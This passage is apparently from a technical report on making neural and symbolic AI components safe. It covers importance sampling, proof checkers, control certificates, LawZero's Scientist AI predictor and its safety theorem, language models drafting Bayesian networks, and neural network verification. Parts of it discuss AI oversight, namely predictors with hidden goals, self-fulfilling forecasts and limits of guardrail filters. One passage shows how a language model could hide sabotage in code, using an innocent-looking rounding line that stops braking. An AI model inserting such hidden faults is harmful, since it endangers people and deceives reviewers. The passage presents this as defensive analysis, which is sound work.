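where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. If it does not move, it counts x again. The unknown constant cancels because p appears above and below the line. To see why the rule works, multiply p(x) by the probability of proposing x′ and then accepting it. The result is the smaller of p(x) q(x′ | x) and p(x′) q(x | x′), and the journey back gives the same number. Equal amounts of probability therefore flow both ways between any two scenes, so the posterior stays unchanged once the algorithm reaches it. The share of time spent in each scene approaches its posterior probability from any starting point, provided that the proposals can eventually lead to every possible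 scene.

Both methods converge to the correct answer as the number of samples grows, even with a badly trained network, as long as the network gives every possible scene some probability. Importance weights cannot restore a scene that the network never proposes. *Flow Matching for Atmospheric Retrieval of Exoplanets* (2024), which uses these weights to correct a network that infers what a distant planet's atmosphere contains, stresses that the proposals must cover every region where the posterior has any probability.

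### The explanation that never comes up

A very rare scene causes nearly the same problem. Suppose the camera raises an alarm beside a parked van, and the street model assigns a posterior probability of 0.5 each to a poster on the van and a pedestrian next to it. The network was trained on footage with many posters, so it proposes the pedestrian only once in 1,000 draws. The importance weights are then about 0.5 for the poster and 500 for the pedestrian. The vehicle has time for only 100 draws, so the pedestrian will probably not appear in any of them.

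| Draws with a pedestrian | Chance of this | Estimated probability of a pedestrian | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.91 | 1.2 |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | 0.95 or more | 2.2 or more |

The correct probability of a pedestrian is 0.50, but no run of 100 draws can give an estimate close to that. In nine runs out of ten the vehicle drives on, even though the braking threshold is 0.03.

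The last column shows the most common diagnostic, the effective sample size (Σw)² / Σw², which estimates how many draws from the true posterior would be equally informative. The effective sample size, the estimated variance and the Metropolis-Hastings acceptance rate look bad only when the network has found the pedestrian. In the runs that miss the pedestrian, all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is at its maximum, the estimated variance is zero, and Metropolis-Hastings would have accepted every proposal.

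About 3,000 draws would give a 95% chance of seeing the pedestrian at least once, and about 25,000 would bring the typical error down to five percentage points. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a general rule that the number of draws needed is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) over the posterior. The rule requires most of the log weights to be close to that average. In the van example they aren't, and the 16 draws given by the formula are far too few. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the cases that the original theorem leaves open.

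Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that the usual variance test is flawed in principle. For any tolerance, the test will probably report success within a fixed number of draws, the same for every problem, even though some problems need arbitrarily many. Their bound on that number is astronomically large, so the theorem matters little in practice, but they also show that the test gives a misleading result in a simple coin-tossing example. They propose monitoring the largest single draw's share of the total weight, then give a counterexample to this proposal that is almost identical to the van example.

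Trained networks do fail in this way. In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu (2026) tested samplers on a distribution with eight separate clusters. A sampler that reproduced a single cluster exactly had an effective sample size of about 99% of the maximum while missing 87% of the probability. Neural networks that reached only two of the clusters scored between 91% and 97% while missing 78% to 87%. Mousavi and Elvira (2026) point out in *Beyond Effective Sample Size* that a high score shows only that no small group of draws dominates the weights. A low score is more informative. *Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) reports that in gravitational-wave research low scores flagged data unlike anything in the training set.

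Xu addresses this by searching for high-probability regions from many starting points and comparing them with where the sampler's draws fall. On artificial test problems, this measured the share of probability the sampler missed to within 0.001, using less than 3% of the computation needed for training. Xu shows that no method, including this one, can prove from a finite number of evaluations that nothing is missing, because the missing probability may lie at points that were not evaluated.

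Engineers with a readable model know which variable matters, so they can also make the system include a pedestrian in half of its draws, regardless of the network's output. In the van example, the weights would then be equal because the draws would match the model's probabilities, and a typical error of five percentage points would require 100 draws instead of 25,000. This protects only against omissions that someone anticipated. In scenes with a pedestrian, the network might still almost never propose a child crouching behind the wheel.

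### When one check settles the matter

Sampling is fragile because the answer depends on everything the network leaves out. Other tasks need only one good candidate, which a single check can verify.

Mathematical proof is the clearest case. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof. A language model that writes invalid proofs 999 times out of 1,000 wastes computing time but does not get a false theorem accepted.

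In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) compares two ways of repairing small logic programs until they match a target on every input. Both used the same exact checker to test each attempt, so only the search differed. One search tried candidates blindly. The other received an input on which the last attempt had failed and skipped all candidates that would also fail on it. In the largest test, this reduced the average number of calls to the checker from 1,094 to about 10, but both searches solved the same 2,187 targets. Lu used no neural network, but the same reasoning applies to neural proposers. A better proposer finds acceptable answers sooner but doesn't change which answers are acceptable.

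Such a design can therefore be sound, meaning that whatever the system accepts is correct, without verification of the network. A bad network can still leave the system without an answer, so a vehicle needs a safe default such as braking. The checker does need verification, because a bug in it could let a wrong candidate through, and a powerful search is good at finding such bugs. People must also examine the specification, including how it defines a pedestrian.

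A second neural network cannot simply replace the checker. Lu shows that repeating a randomised check and taking the majority verdict makes the chance of error fall exponentially with the number of runs, but only if the runs are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong by a fixed margin. A language model that misreads a safety rule will probably misread it every time, so repeated agreement between its runs is weak evidence that the verdict is correct.

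### Certificates for controllers

The same approach works for machines that move. A certificate is a function of the system's state that meets a few conditions that guarantee the system is safe or stable.

| Certificate | Conditions | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function B | B ≤ 0 at every starting state; B > 0 at every unsafe state; a step from any state with B ≤ 0 leads to another such state | The system never becomes unsafe |
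| Lyapunov function V | V is 0 at the target and positive elsewhere; every step from any other state lowers V | The system settles at the target |

The Lyapunov result also requires continuous functions and a closed, bounded region that the system cannot leave.

For braking, we can write a barrier function by hand. Suppose a pedestrian stands d metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at v metres per second, and full braking slows the vehicle by 8 metres per second every second. Let B = v²/16 − d, the stopping distance minus the distance left. If the vehicle reaches the pedestrian while still moving, d is zero and B is positive. Under full braking both terms fall at the same rate, so B does not change. A controller that always starts full braking before B rises above zero will therefore never hit the pedestrian. At 50 km/h, it must brake from about 12 metres away. On ice, where braking might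 be only a quarter as strong, it would need about 48 metres, and the certificate for dry roads would no longer apply.

Finding such a function by hand is hard for a vehicle that also steers and skids, so engineers train a neural network to represent it, penalizing the network for every sampled state that breaks a condition. A checker must then prove that the conditions hold for all states in the region, including those between the samples. If it finds a violation, the engineers add that state to the training data, retrain the network and check it again. Britain's research agency ARIA funds work on such certificates.

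Nobody has to trust the training process, since a bad function fails the check. Certificates reduce the question of whether a controller is safe to a few inequalities over neural networks. These still take a lot of work to prove, because the check has to cover the learned function at every state, and the controller too if it is also a neural network.

### When the network is the answer

A faster design omits the correction. Engineers run the symbolic model forwards to generate millions of simulated scenes and their sensor readings, then train a network to infer the scenes from the readings. The trained network estimates a posterior in one pass. Engineers can check some of these estimates against exact answers in the laboratory, but only if the model is small enough for them to compute the exact posterior.

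The most ambitious design of this sort is the Scientist AI of LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Its central part, the Predictor, is a neural network that takes a statement in plain language and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor returns 0.05. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, suggest that it could also estimate the probability that steering left would keep a vehicle from hitting a child crossing the road.

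Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define the training target as a Bayesian posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement, x is its context and Dₙ is a fixed set of n observations. P₀ is a prior over causal models of the world, each written as a program. This prior might, for example, favour shorter programs. The training objective must be zero only if the Predictor agrees with this posterior on every query. The paper sets out requirements for such a system, which LawZero is still building.

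The causal models are symbolic in principle, but nobody writes them out. A second component, the Explainer, provides readable fragments by proposing statements relevant to a query, such as "there is a poster on the van". The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system averages over them. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to the tradition of checking untrusted provers with trusted verifiers. But the verifier here is a neural network, so Lu's warning about learned judges applies.

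The fragments do allow a partial check. Suppose the Predictor gives a probability of 0.02 for a pedestrian, 0.5 for a poster on the van, 0.01 for a pedestrian if there is a poster, and 0.60 for a pedestrian if there isn't. The last three numbers imply that the probability of a pedestrian is about 0.31, so at least one of the four is wrong. Training can penalise such contradictions without access to the true posterior, but consistent probabilities can still be wrong.

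### Facts, claims and consequences

A network that learns to continue human text also learns to imitate people, including their lies and ambitions. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to label all training data before the Predictor learns from it, a step they call contextualisation. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems are labelled as facts. Almost everything else is labelled as a communication act, a record that a source said something at a certain time. For example, the false claim "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes a true record that the Flat Earth Society published it.

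The Explainer must always include "the claim is true" as a possible reason somebody made the claim, so the Predictor must also estimate the probability that it is true. Users who ask questions in the form reserved for facts should then get the Predictor's own estimate instead of what a person would say.

The second safeguard, called consequence invariance, is that training must never reward the Predictor for what its answers cause. Otherwise it could learn to make its own predictions come true, like LawZero's example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its answers when asked. The Scaffold, which is ordinary code around the Predictor, uses these forecasts as a guardrail. It compares the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it does not, and withholds the answer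 when the difference is too large.

### What the safety argument proves

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, using it would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a limit set by its designers. Their main theorem says that at any step of training

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group of random, untrained networks with nearly the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous network after training would be at most one in a million. The proof sorts the Predictors into narrow bands by loss, applies both limits to each band and adds up the results, so the argument depends almost entirely on the claim that R and C are small.

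| Condition | Support in the paper |
|---|---|
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss (small R) | A structural argument, with no proof for any particular harm |
| Training does not favour them (small C) | An assumption, made plausible by consequence invariance |
| The exact posterior behind the guardrail would itself be safe over a whole deployment | An assumption to check for each use, since many small risks can add up |
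| The Predictor understands statements as people mean them | An assumption with informal arguments |

The case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 dangerous messages for each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all. But errors in a neural network are seldom independent. A Predictor that mistakes a reassuring tone for a sign of safety could make all 10,000 errors for that reason, and the share of such Predictors might be closer to 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that the calculation is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the errors required for harm barely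 affect the training loss.

Neither C nor R can be computed in practice. R is especially hard to estimate at low loss, because it describes random networks that predict about as well as trained ones, and random sampling will never find one. The paper proposes that testers search for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but R could still be large even if the search found none.

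### After a finite amount of training

The argument for accuracy applies in the limit of unlimited computation and assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior. If it does, confident errors become rare. For instance, the share of queries on which the Predictor gives a probability above 95% while the posterior is below 90% shrinks towards zero, though some of these queries may remain after any finite amount of training. Bengio and colleagues recommend wide safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is high, but they leave to future work how large the error is for a given amount of computation.

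An average over queries offers a vehicle limited protection, because dangerous moments are rare and barely affect the average. A Predictor could be accurate on almost every street and still give a probability of 0.001 for the pedestrian beside the van. The safety theorem applies to partly trained networks, but the safety case covers the risk that the Predictor develops hidden goals of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that it does not cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agents built on top of the Predictor. For a braking system, honest mistakes are the main concern, and engineers would have to measure them on real roads, as they would for any other network.

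### Objections and replies

The most important objection to readable models is that the meaning of unobserved variables could drift away from their wording. Bengio (2025) named this problem in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* when asked which part of the plan might prove hardest. His team replies that the same words recur in paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions, so a wrong meaning should explain the data less well. This reply is less reassuring because reasoning shortcuts can persist in much smaller systems even when extra tasks are added. The paper proposes testing for drift with paraphrases and with pairs of statements that differ in one respect.

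Critics also doubt that a system can learn causes without acting. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum essay responding to an earlier version of the proposal, argues that passive data cannot settle which causal model is right. That is true of some pairs of models, such as the chain and the fork in the braking example. But the Predictor's data would include the results of experiments people have run. Where those results don't settle the direction of an arrow, the correct posterior is uncertain, and the system would take longer to resolve the question than one that could run its own experiments.

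The same essay warns that a request for a cancer cure might produce a plan that includes building a dangerous agent. The guardrail is meant to withhold such a plan, but whether it does depends on the Predictor's own estimate of the harm and on how well the designers have defined harm. Bengio and colleagues call defining harm a very difficult question and do not resolve it.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that a guardrail that filters prompts cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. It also questions why anyone would use the untrusted AI if the filter were equally capable. One possible answer is that a guardrail can judge proposed actions as well as prompts and refuse whatever it cannot assess, though it would then refuse many harmless requests. Bengio and colleagues do not cover hostile queries in their proof.

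Some predictions also change what they predict. If a forecast that a bank will fail makes customers withdraw their money, either 5% or 90% might turn out to be accurate once published. The Predictor avoids this problem by answering the narrower question of how probable the failure is if the system announces a given number. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that the Scaffold must then choose between several self-consistent forecasts, following written rules that outsiders can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering these "what if we announced it" questions accurately is still an open problem.

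## Language models that write the symbolic model

A neural network can also write the readable model itself, whether that is the graph and tables of a Bayesian network or the code of a probabilistic program. It can finish this work before the system ships, whereas a network that detects pedestrians or extracts facts from documents has to run on every new case. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for AI agents, distinguishes the language model, which writes the code, from the world model, which runs it. The engineers of the braking vehicle could use a large language model at the factory and install only the tables it produced.

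Any mistakes in those tables would affect how the vehicle behaves. For example, if the language model put the camera's false-alarm rate at 5% when the true rate is 2%, that error would be enough to stop the vehicle from braking on a camera alarm alone. The language model can therefore add substantially to the neural share of the system's risk, even though it adds nothing to the neural share of the running system's size.

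### From a description to a model

For the braking example, the work would go through six steps.

1. Engineers describe the problem in words: a vehicle with a camera and a radar must brake for pedestrians.
2. The language model proposes variables, such as the pedestrian, the two sensor reports and rain.
3. It proposes arrows, for instance from the pedestrian and from rain to both reports.
4. It fills in the probabilities, or writes code that contains them.
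5. Software tests the result. It checks that the graph has no cycles and that each row of a table adds up to one, then compares the model's predictions with recordings.
6. People review the model, correct it and approve a fixed version.

Most published experiments cover only some of these steps. Several start from a finished graph, for example, and others stop once they have one.

### Constructability

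A 2024 proposal called constructability was to build whole AI systems this way. A language model would write ordinary code and improve it through small changes, which people and software would review one at a time, as programmers already review each other's work. Small specialised neural networks would handle whatever nobody could yet put into code. Its proponents pointed to the chess program Stockfish, which gained more than 700 rating points before it adopted a neural network in 2020, while its code stayed about the same length.

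They also ran a small trial on photographs of one kind of flower. One small network learned to recognise petals and another learned to recognise the central disk. A third combined the two and recognised flower heads with 85% accuracy. The full system correctly judged whether an image showed the flower 76% of the time, compared with 92% for a plain network of similar size. Half of the test images showed the flower, so guessing would have scored 50%.

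The trial shows that engineers can train named parts separately and join them into a working system, so they can test the petal detector on its own. But the system made three times as many errors as the plain network, and a trial on one flower is little evidence of whether that gap would grow or shrink with a thousand kinds of object. The petal and disk detectors were still neural networks, and the researchers cut up their images with Segment Anything, a large neural network. The trial also hardly tested the main claim, that a language model could write most of the system as plain code.

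Coding models have since become far better at that. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) gave a coding agent unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The agent writes a Python program that predicts what each action will do, and a verifier replays everything seen so far to check that the program reproduces it. The agent also has to keep simplifying its code, replacing special cases with general rules. When the agent carries out a plan, another program compares each predicted screen with the real one and stops at the first difference.

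The agent completed 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and 8 with GPT-5.4. Leading AI systems had scored below 1% on the benchmark in March 2026. The agent played each game only once, and its results varied a lot. On one game, GPT-5.4 got a perfect efficiency score while GPT-5.5 got 58%.

These results support constructability's claim about code more than its claim about perception. Each game is a computer program, so a program that predicts it exactly must exist. Nobody knows whether a program of readable size can recognise flowers in photographs.

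### World models in code

When the rules are known, a language model only has to translate them into code. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach et al., 2025) describes a system that turns a game's written rules and some sample play into Python functions. The functions list the legal moves and compute the position after each one, and an ordinary search algorithm uses them to look ahead. The search avoids illegal moves as long as the code is correct.

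In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), programs of this kind predicted the next position in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four with 100% accuracy. Combined with search, they beat the same language model choosing its own moves, by 29 games to 1 in Connect Four. However, accurate predictions do not guarantee good play, as the paper's title indicates. All the runs in the paper cost about $2.

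Code also avoids the small errors that build up when a neural network predicts one step after another. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), the verified code matched the true rules exactly for 20 steps. A language model predicting each step itself made its first error at step 2.3 on average, across only three runs.

Rules that nobody has written down are harder to discover. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) tested code-writing methods on a robot arm with two joints, where the joint angles determine the position of the fingertip. All the earlier methods, run with three different language models, produced programs that wrongly moved the fingertip as if it were floating freely. Agreement between programs written by different language models is therefore weak evidence that they are correct. The paper's own method prompts a language model for six programs of different kinds,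 fits the constants in each to recorded data, and keeps the one that best predicts recordings that weren't used in the fitting.

Another approach is to combine many small programs instead of writing one large one. *PoE-World* (2025) reports that this was the only tested method that scored any points in Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult Atari game, even though the demonstration it learned from scored none.

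### Programs written for one question

Everyday questions don't come with a set of rules, so the language model must also choose which factors are relevant. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* describes a system that writes a new probabilistic program for each short story about a sports contest. It uses Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model, and works in four stages.

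First, the language model translates each sentence into a line of code. For example, "Fey and Ollie lost to Lane and Jamie" becomes a condition that every simulated contest must meet. Next, it writes down relevant background knowledge, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which variables depend on which. It writes eight versions of this and picks the one it scores highest. It then writes the full program. Finally, ordinary inference software uses the program and the reported results to estimate how strong each athlete is or who will win next.

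The researchers compared the programs' answers with people's in three experiments. In the first, 78 people read stories that spelled out how strength, effort and results were related. In the second, 80 people read versions that only named the variables. In the third, 20 people judged stories to which other people had added surprises, such as an energy drink or a pulled muscle. The programs' answers generally matched people's about as closely as one half of the participants matched the other half. The same language model matched people less well when it answered directly or reasoned in words, especially in the third experiment, though the difference was small in stories about biathlon.

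This measures how closely the programs agree with people, who may be wrong. The researchers expect newer reasoning models to do better at both answering directly and writing programs.

A program only had to run and return an answer to be accepted, so mistakes got through. Some programs left out an average specified in their own background notes. Many failed to carry an injury over to later matches until the researchers supplied functions for handling time. One published example has a subtler mistake. Its background notes describe newcomers to canoe racing as probably weaker and likely to try less hard, but the code defines a newcomer as someone who is weak and makes little effort. This rules out strong newcomers, so given that Quinn is new to the sport, the program always infers that Quinn is weak. The program runs without an error, but someone reading that line carefully can find the mistake.

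### Arrows proposed by language models

Researchers can test proposed graphs more directly by comparing them with published Bayesian networks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's o3 to draw a whole graph in one answer from descriptions of the variables. The model had to give the graph twice, as a list of arrows and as a list of each variable's parents, and software rejected answers in which the two lists disagreed or the arrows formed a cycle. The table shows how many arrows must be added, removed or reversed to correct each graph. Hill climbing, a standard algorithm that improves a graph one arrow at a time, used 100 records and no descriptions.

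| Network | Subject | Errors with no arrows at all | Errors, o3 | Errors, hill climbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Lung disease | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Child | Heart disease in newborns | 25 | 21.6 | 20 |
| Insurance | Car insurance | 52 | 35.6 | 54 |
| Alarm | Intensive care | 46 | 41.8 | 50 |
| Hailfinder | Severe weather | 66 | 76.8 | 72 |

For Hailfinder, a graph with no edges would have been closer to the true network than the graph from either method. More capable language models did not always produce better graphs. On Alarm, o3-pro made 44.8 errors, the older GPT-4o made 32, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made 14.2.

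The perfect score on Asia may come from memory, since the network is a textbook example and o3 could reproduce it from the variable names alone. Zhang and colleagues argue against memorisation because results on larger networks got worse when o3 received only names or only descriptions. We would expect the same drop if o3 remembered the small network and had to work out the large ones. On three newer, less familiar networks, o3 beat hill climbing once and lost twice.

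With more data, language models and algorithms make different mistakes. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, Kitson and Constantinou (2026) compared three inexpensive language models with three algorithms, given 10,000 records each, on 26 published networks. They renamed the variables to make the networks harder to recognise. The language models found 60% of the true arrows and the algorithms found 80%. But the language models got the direction right for 96% of the arrows they found, compared with 77% for the algorithms, which often cannot tell cause from effect using data alone.

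Averaging the two sources gave a better graph than either one alone for 22 of the 26 networks. The algorithms probably did better in this experiment than they would on real data, because the records came from the networks themselves and had no gaps or measurement errors.

There is less evidence on how language models compare with human experts. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), a language model did better than a simulated expert on three networks and worse on two, including Alarm. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025) found fewer logical inconsistencies in a language model's healthcare graph than in graphs built from data using a statistical criterion, but calls for further studies with human experts.

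### Probabilities proposed by language models

Even a correct graph needs probabilities, and there can be a lot of them. A yes-or-no variable with four parents, each with three possible values, needs 81 probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' values. Few experts could supply these from intuition, and data rarely cover every combination.

Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, gave language models the correct graphs of 80 published networks and asked for the probability tables. Most models came closer to the published numbers than a guess that gives every value the same probability. Asking about each value separately and rescaling the answers to add up to one usually worked better. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than comparable models that answered without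 extended reasoning.

These estimates are most useful as a starting point that data can correct. The method treats the language model's answer as if it came from a number of imaginary observations, α:

p = (α × q + c) / (α + n)

Here q is the language model's probability, n is the number of real observations and c is how many of them had the value in question. Suppose the language model outputs a 5% false-alarm rate for the camera, and engineers give this the weight of 10 observations. If a test on 50 empty scenes produces one false alarm, the new estimate is (0.5 + 1) / 60, or 2.5%. The vehicle brakes on the camera alone only when the rate is below 3.3%, so this short test has corrected a guess that would have dangerously prevented it from doing so.

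In the experiments, the language model's estimates combined with three real observations were more accurate than 30 observations alone. With 10,000 observations, the data alone was more accurate. However, unusual combinations of parent values may never appear in the data, and for those the final table contains only the language model's guess. Nafar and colleagues warn that beating a uniform guess does not make these numbers fit for safety-critical use.

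Some procedures can make a language model's guesses look like measurements. Rahul and Chowdhury (2026), in *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*, have a language model play a panel of survey respondents, then drop the extreme answers and average the rest. Their example, about whether people intend to consult an Ayurvedic doctor, has eight variables and 99 probabilities. After building the network, they generate artificial data from it and use the data to "refine" its probability tables. This step cannot make the probabilities more accurate, because the data contain only what the language model put into the tables, plus random noise.

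### What a reviewer has to catch

Wrong arrows are often plausible. In Kitson and Constantinou's experiment, only 7% of the language models' false arrows were true arrows pointing backwards. Another 31% skipped a step, such as an arrow straight from rain to missed pedestrians when rain acts only by wetting the lens. A further 30% joined two effects of the same cause, such as an arrow from the camera report to the radar report in the braking network. A reviewer who checks only whether two variables are related will approve the last two kinds.

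Missing arrows are harder to notice than extra ones and can do more harm. An extra arrow makes a table larger, but correct numbers can still cancel its effect. When a true arrow is missing, no numbers can fully represent the connection. The language models missed 40% of the true arrows, and nothing on the page draws a reviewer's attention to them. Missing variables are even worse, because if nobody has thought of rain, no one will ask whether it should have an arrow to the radar.

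Invented probabilities look the same as measured ones in a program. The sports programs, for example, give an athlete a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in a match and reduce an injured athlete's strength by 30%. Invented numbers are harmless in a story about tug-of-war, but in a safety-critical model every number needs a recorded source so that a reviewer can tell a test result from a guess.

Code can also hide faults on purpose. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write programs in the language C that look innocent but do something malicious, ideally in a way that would pass for an honest mistake. A language model, or someone who has tampered with one, could do the same. For example, the braking code might contain these lines:

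```
p = round(p, 1)      # tidy the value for the display
brake = p > 0.03
```

When the camera reports a pedestrian and the radar doesn't, the first line rounds 0.048 down to zero, and the vehicle drives on. The line looks like routine cleanup, and an obvious test would pass because the vehicle still brakes when both sensors raise an alarm. A reviewer cannot tell whether the line is sabotage or carelessness, so protecting against malicious code requires protecting against ordinary bugs too.

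Strict limits on the code make this easier. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has rules for C that forbid recursion and require every loop to have a limit that software can confirm. A Bayesian network is more restricted still, because engineers can use the same trusted inference code for every network. Sabotage would then have to be in a variable, an arrow or a number, which is still possible because a false-alarm rate of 5% looks no more suspicious than one of 2%.

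### The cost of writing and the cost of review

Language models can write a symbolic model's graph quickly and cheaply. In April 2026, a request for a graph cost Kitson and Constantinou at most half a cent and took about 20 seconds on average. Cypko, Salim and colleagues (2025) write in *Large language models with retrieval-augmented generation enhance expert modelling of Bayesian network* that building a simplified medical network with 94 variables by hand may take 40 hours of teamwork, and one with over 1,000 variables two to three years.

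The effort of reviewing a network has not fallen as much. A network with 94 variables has 4,371 pairs of variables, and for each pair it either includes an arrow or implies that neither variable directly affects the other. At one minute per pair, checking them all would take 73 hours, longer than building the network by hand. Experts who build a network themselves consider many of these pairs along the way. If they start from a language model's draft, they still have to consider them but may be tempted to skip them.

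Cypko and colleagues also tested a tool that suggests variables and connections, based on medical guidelines and textbooks, for a clinician to accept or change. Four clinicians each took about 50 minutes to build a network of 9 to 14 variables for judging the spread of throat cancer. The two more experienced ones built larger networks but made some causal errors, while the beginners kept more closely to the prescribed structure. The study had only four participants and no comparison group, so we can't tell how much time the tool saved.

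Nobody could read all of a very large model. Constructability's proponents estimated that someone who learned one concept a minute for 20 years without a break would know about 10 million. At ten lines of code each, that is 100 million lines, roughly the size of Apple's macOS. A reviewer who checked one concept a minute during normal working hours would need more than 80 years to check them all. *Research Agenda* compares reading its proposed world model to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. Its method is meant to make this manageable by finding the shortest description in a language such as Python, which would define each idea once and reuse it. But the shortest code is not always the clearest, and the proposal says to expect some untidiness of this kind.

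### What automated tests add

Automated tests can take over much of the routine work. Replaying old observations, as Rodionov's verifier does, shows whether a change has broken something that used to work. Testing the model's predictions on recordings not used to build it reveals rules that fit only the earlier data. Software can also check every missing arrow in a Bayesian network against data and send a reviewer only the suspicious ones. For small models, a solver can check every possible input. It would find the rounding fault immediately, because the braking network has only four combinations of reports.

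Tests can be far longer than the program they check. The widely trusted database program SQLite has about 590 lines of tests for every line of code. A language model could write most of the tests, but it would probably repeat its misunderstandings in them. If it mistakenly treats a robot's fingertip as floating freely, its tests will count that as correct. Recordings from the real system avoid this problem, but they cover only the recorded situations.

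How much review is practical also depends on how long the model will be used. A manufacturer can spend months reviewing one braking model and then install it in a million vehicles. A system that writes a new program for every question leaves no time for a person to read each program, so its safety depends on the tests and on the limits engineers place on what it may write.

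## Verifying a neural network on its own

Unlike a symbolic model written by a language model, the braking vehicle's camera detector has no tables or rules to review, so engineers must examine the network itself. Software can now prove properties of many neural networks, but for a camera detector, it is often harder to specify which properties to prove.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification of a network f starts with a set X of inputs and a set S of safe outputs. The claim is that

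f(x) is in S for every x in X

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that verifiers, like the solver for Bayesian networks, search for a counterexample, which here is an input in X whose output is unsafe. A verifier may run out of time and return "unknown".

A very small network is enough to show the main methods. It has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and its output is

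y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the specification requires that y never exceed 1. Testing a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 gives y = 0.7, which meets the specification, but infinitely many other inputs remain untested.

Bound propagation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for the second term, so y is at most 2. This bound is true but too weak to prove the specification, because the calculation treats the two terms as independent when they can never both be positive.

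Splitting the problem into two cases tightens the bound. If a is at least b, the second term is zero and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If a is less than b, the first term is zero and y = b − a, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the specification holds. In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier divides the problem whenever the bounds are too loose, bounds each part, and divides again any part it still cannot settle.

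Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. Linear bound propagation tracks how each quantity depends on the inputs. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the straight line (x + 1)/2. The first term is therefore at most (a − b + 1)/2 and the second at most (b − a + 1)/2. When we add these bounds, a and b cancel and leave 1, without any splitting. But linear bounds are sometimes too loose. The formula ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a − b − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5, but the best such lines give a bound of only 0.75, so the verifier has to split on whether a − b exceeds 0.5.

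Errors from plain ranges also build up with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used them for some of the intermediate layers, the final bounds moved by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one.

### Why the worst case is exponential

Every ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative may need a split, so k such ReLUs can produce 2ᵏ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ when k is 300. Verifiers usually need to check far fewer, because the bounds show that many ReLUs stay on or off throughout X, and a single bound can settle a huge number of cases at once.

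No known method avoids exponential growth in running time on every network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the paper on Reluplex, a 2017 verifier, with showing that the problem is NP-complete. It is this hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Each input stands for a statement that may be true or false, and the output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy every condition. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which nobody knows how to do. Four tools still solved all 100 networks of this kind, with up to 100 inputs each, in the annual competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

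Memory is a more immediate limit. The leading verifiers run on graphics processors, whose memory must hold both the weights and the coefficients of the bounds. For a network with one very wide hidden layer, Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes, although the weights took up only 4. Splitting the work between two processors halved the memory needed on each.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

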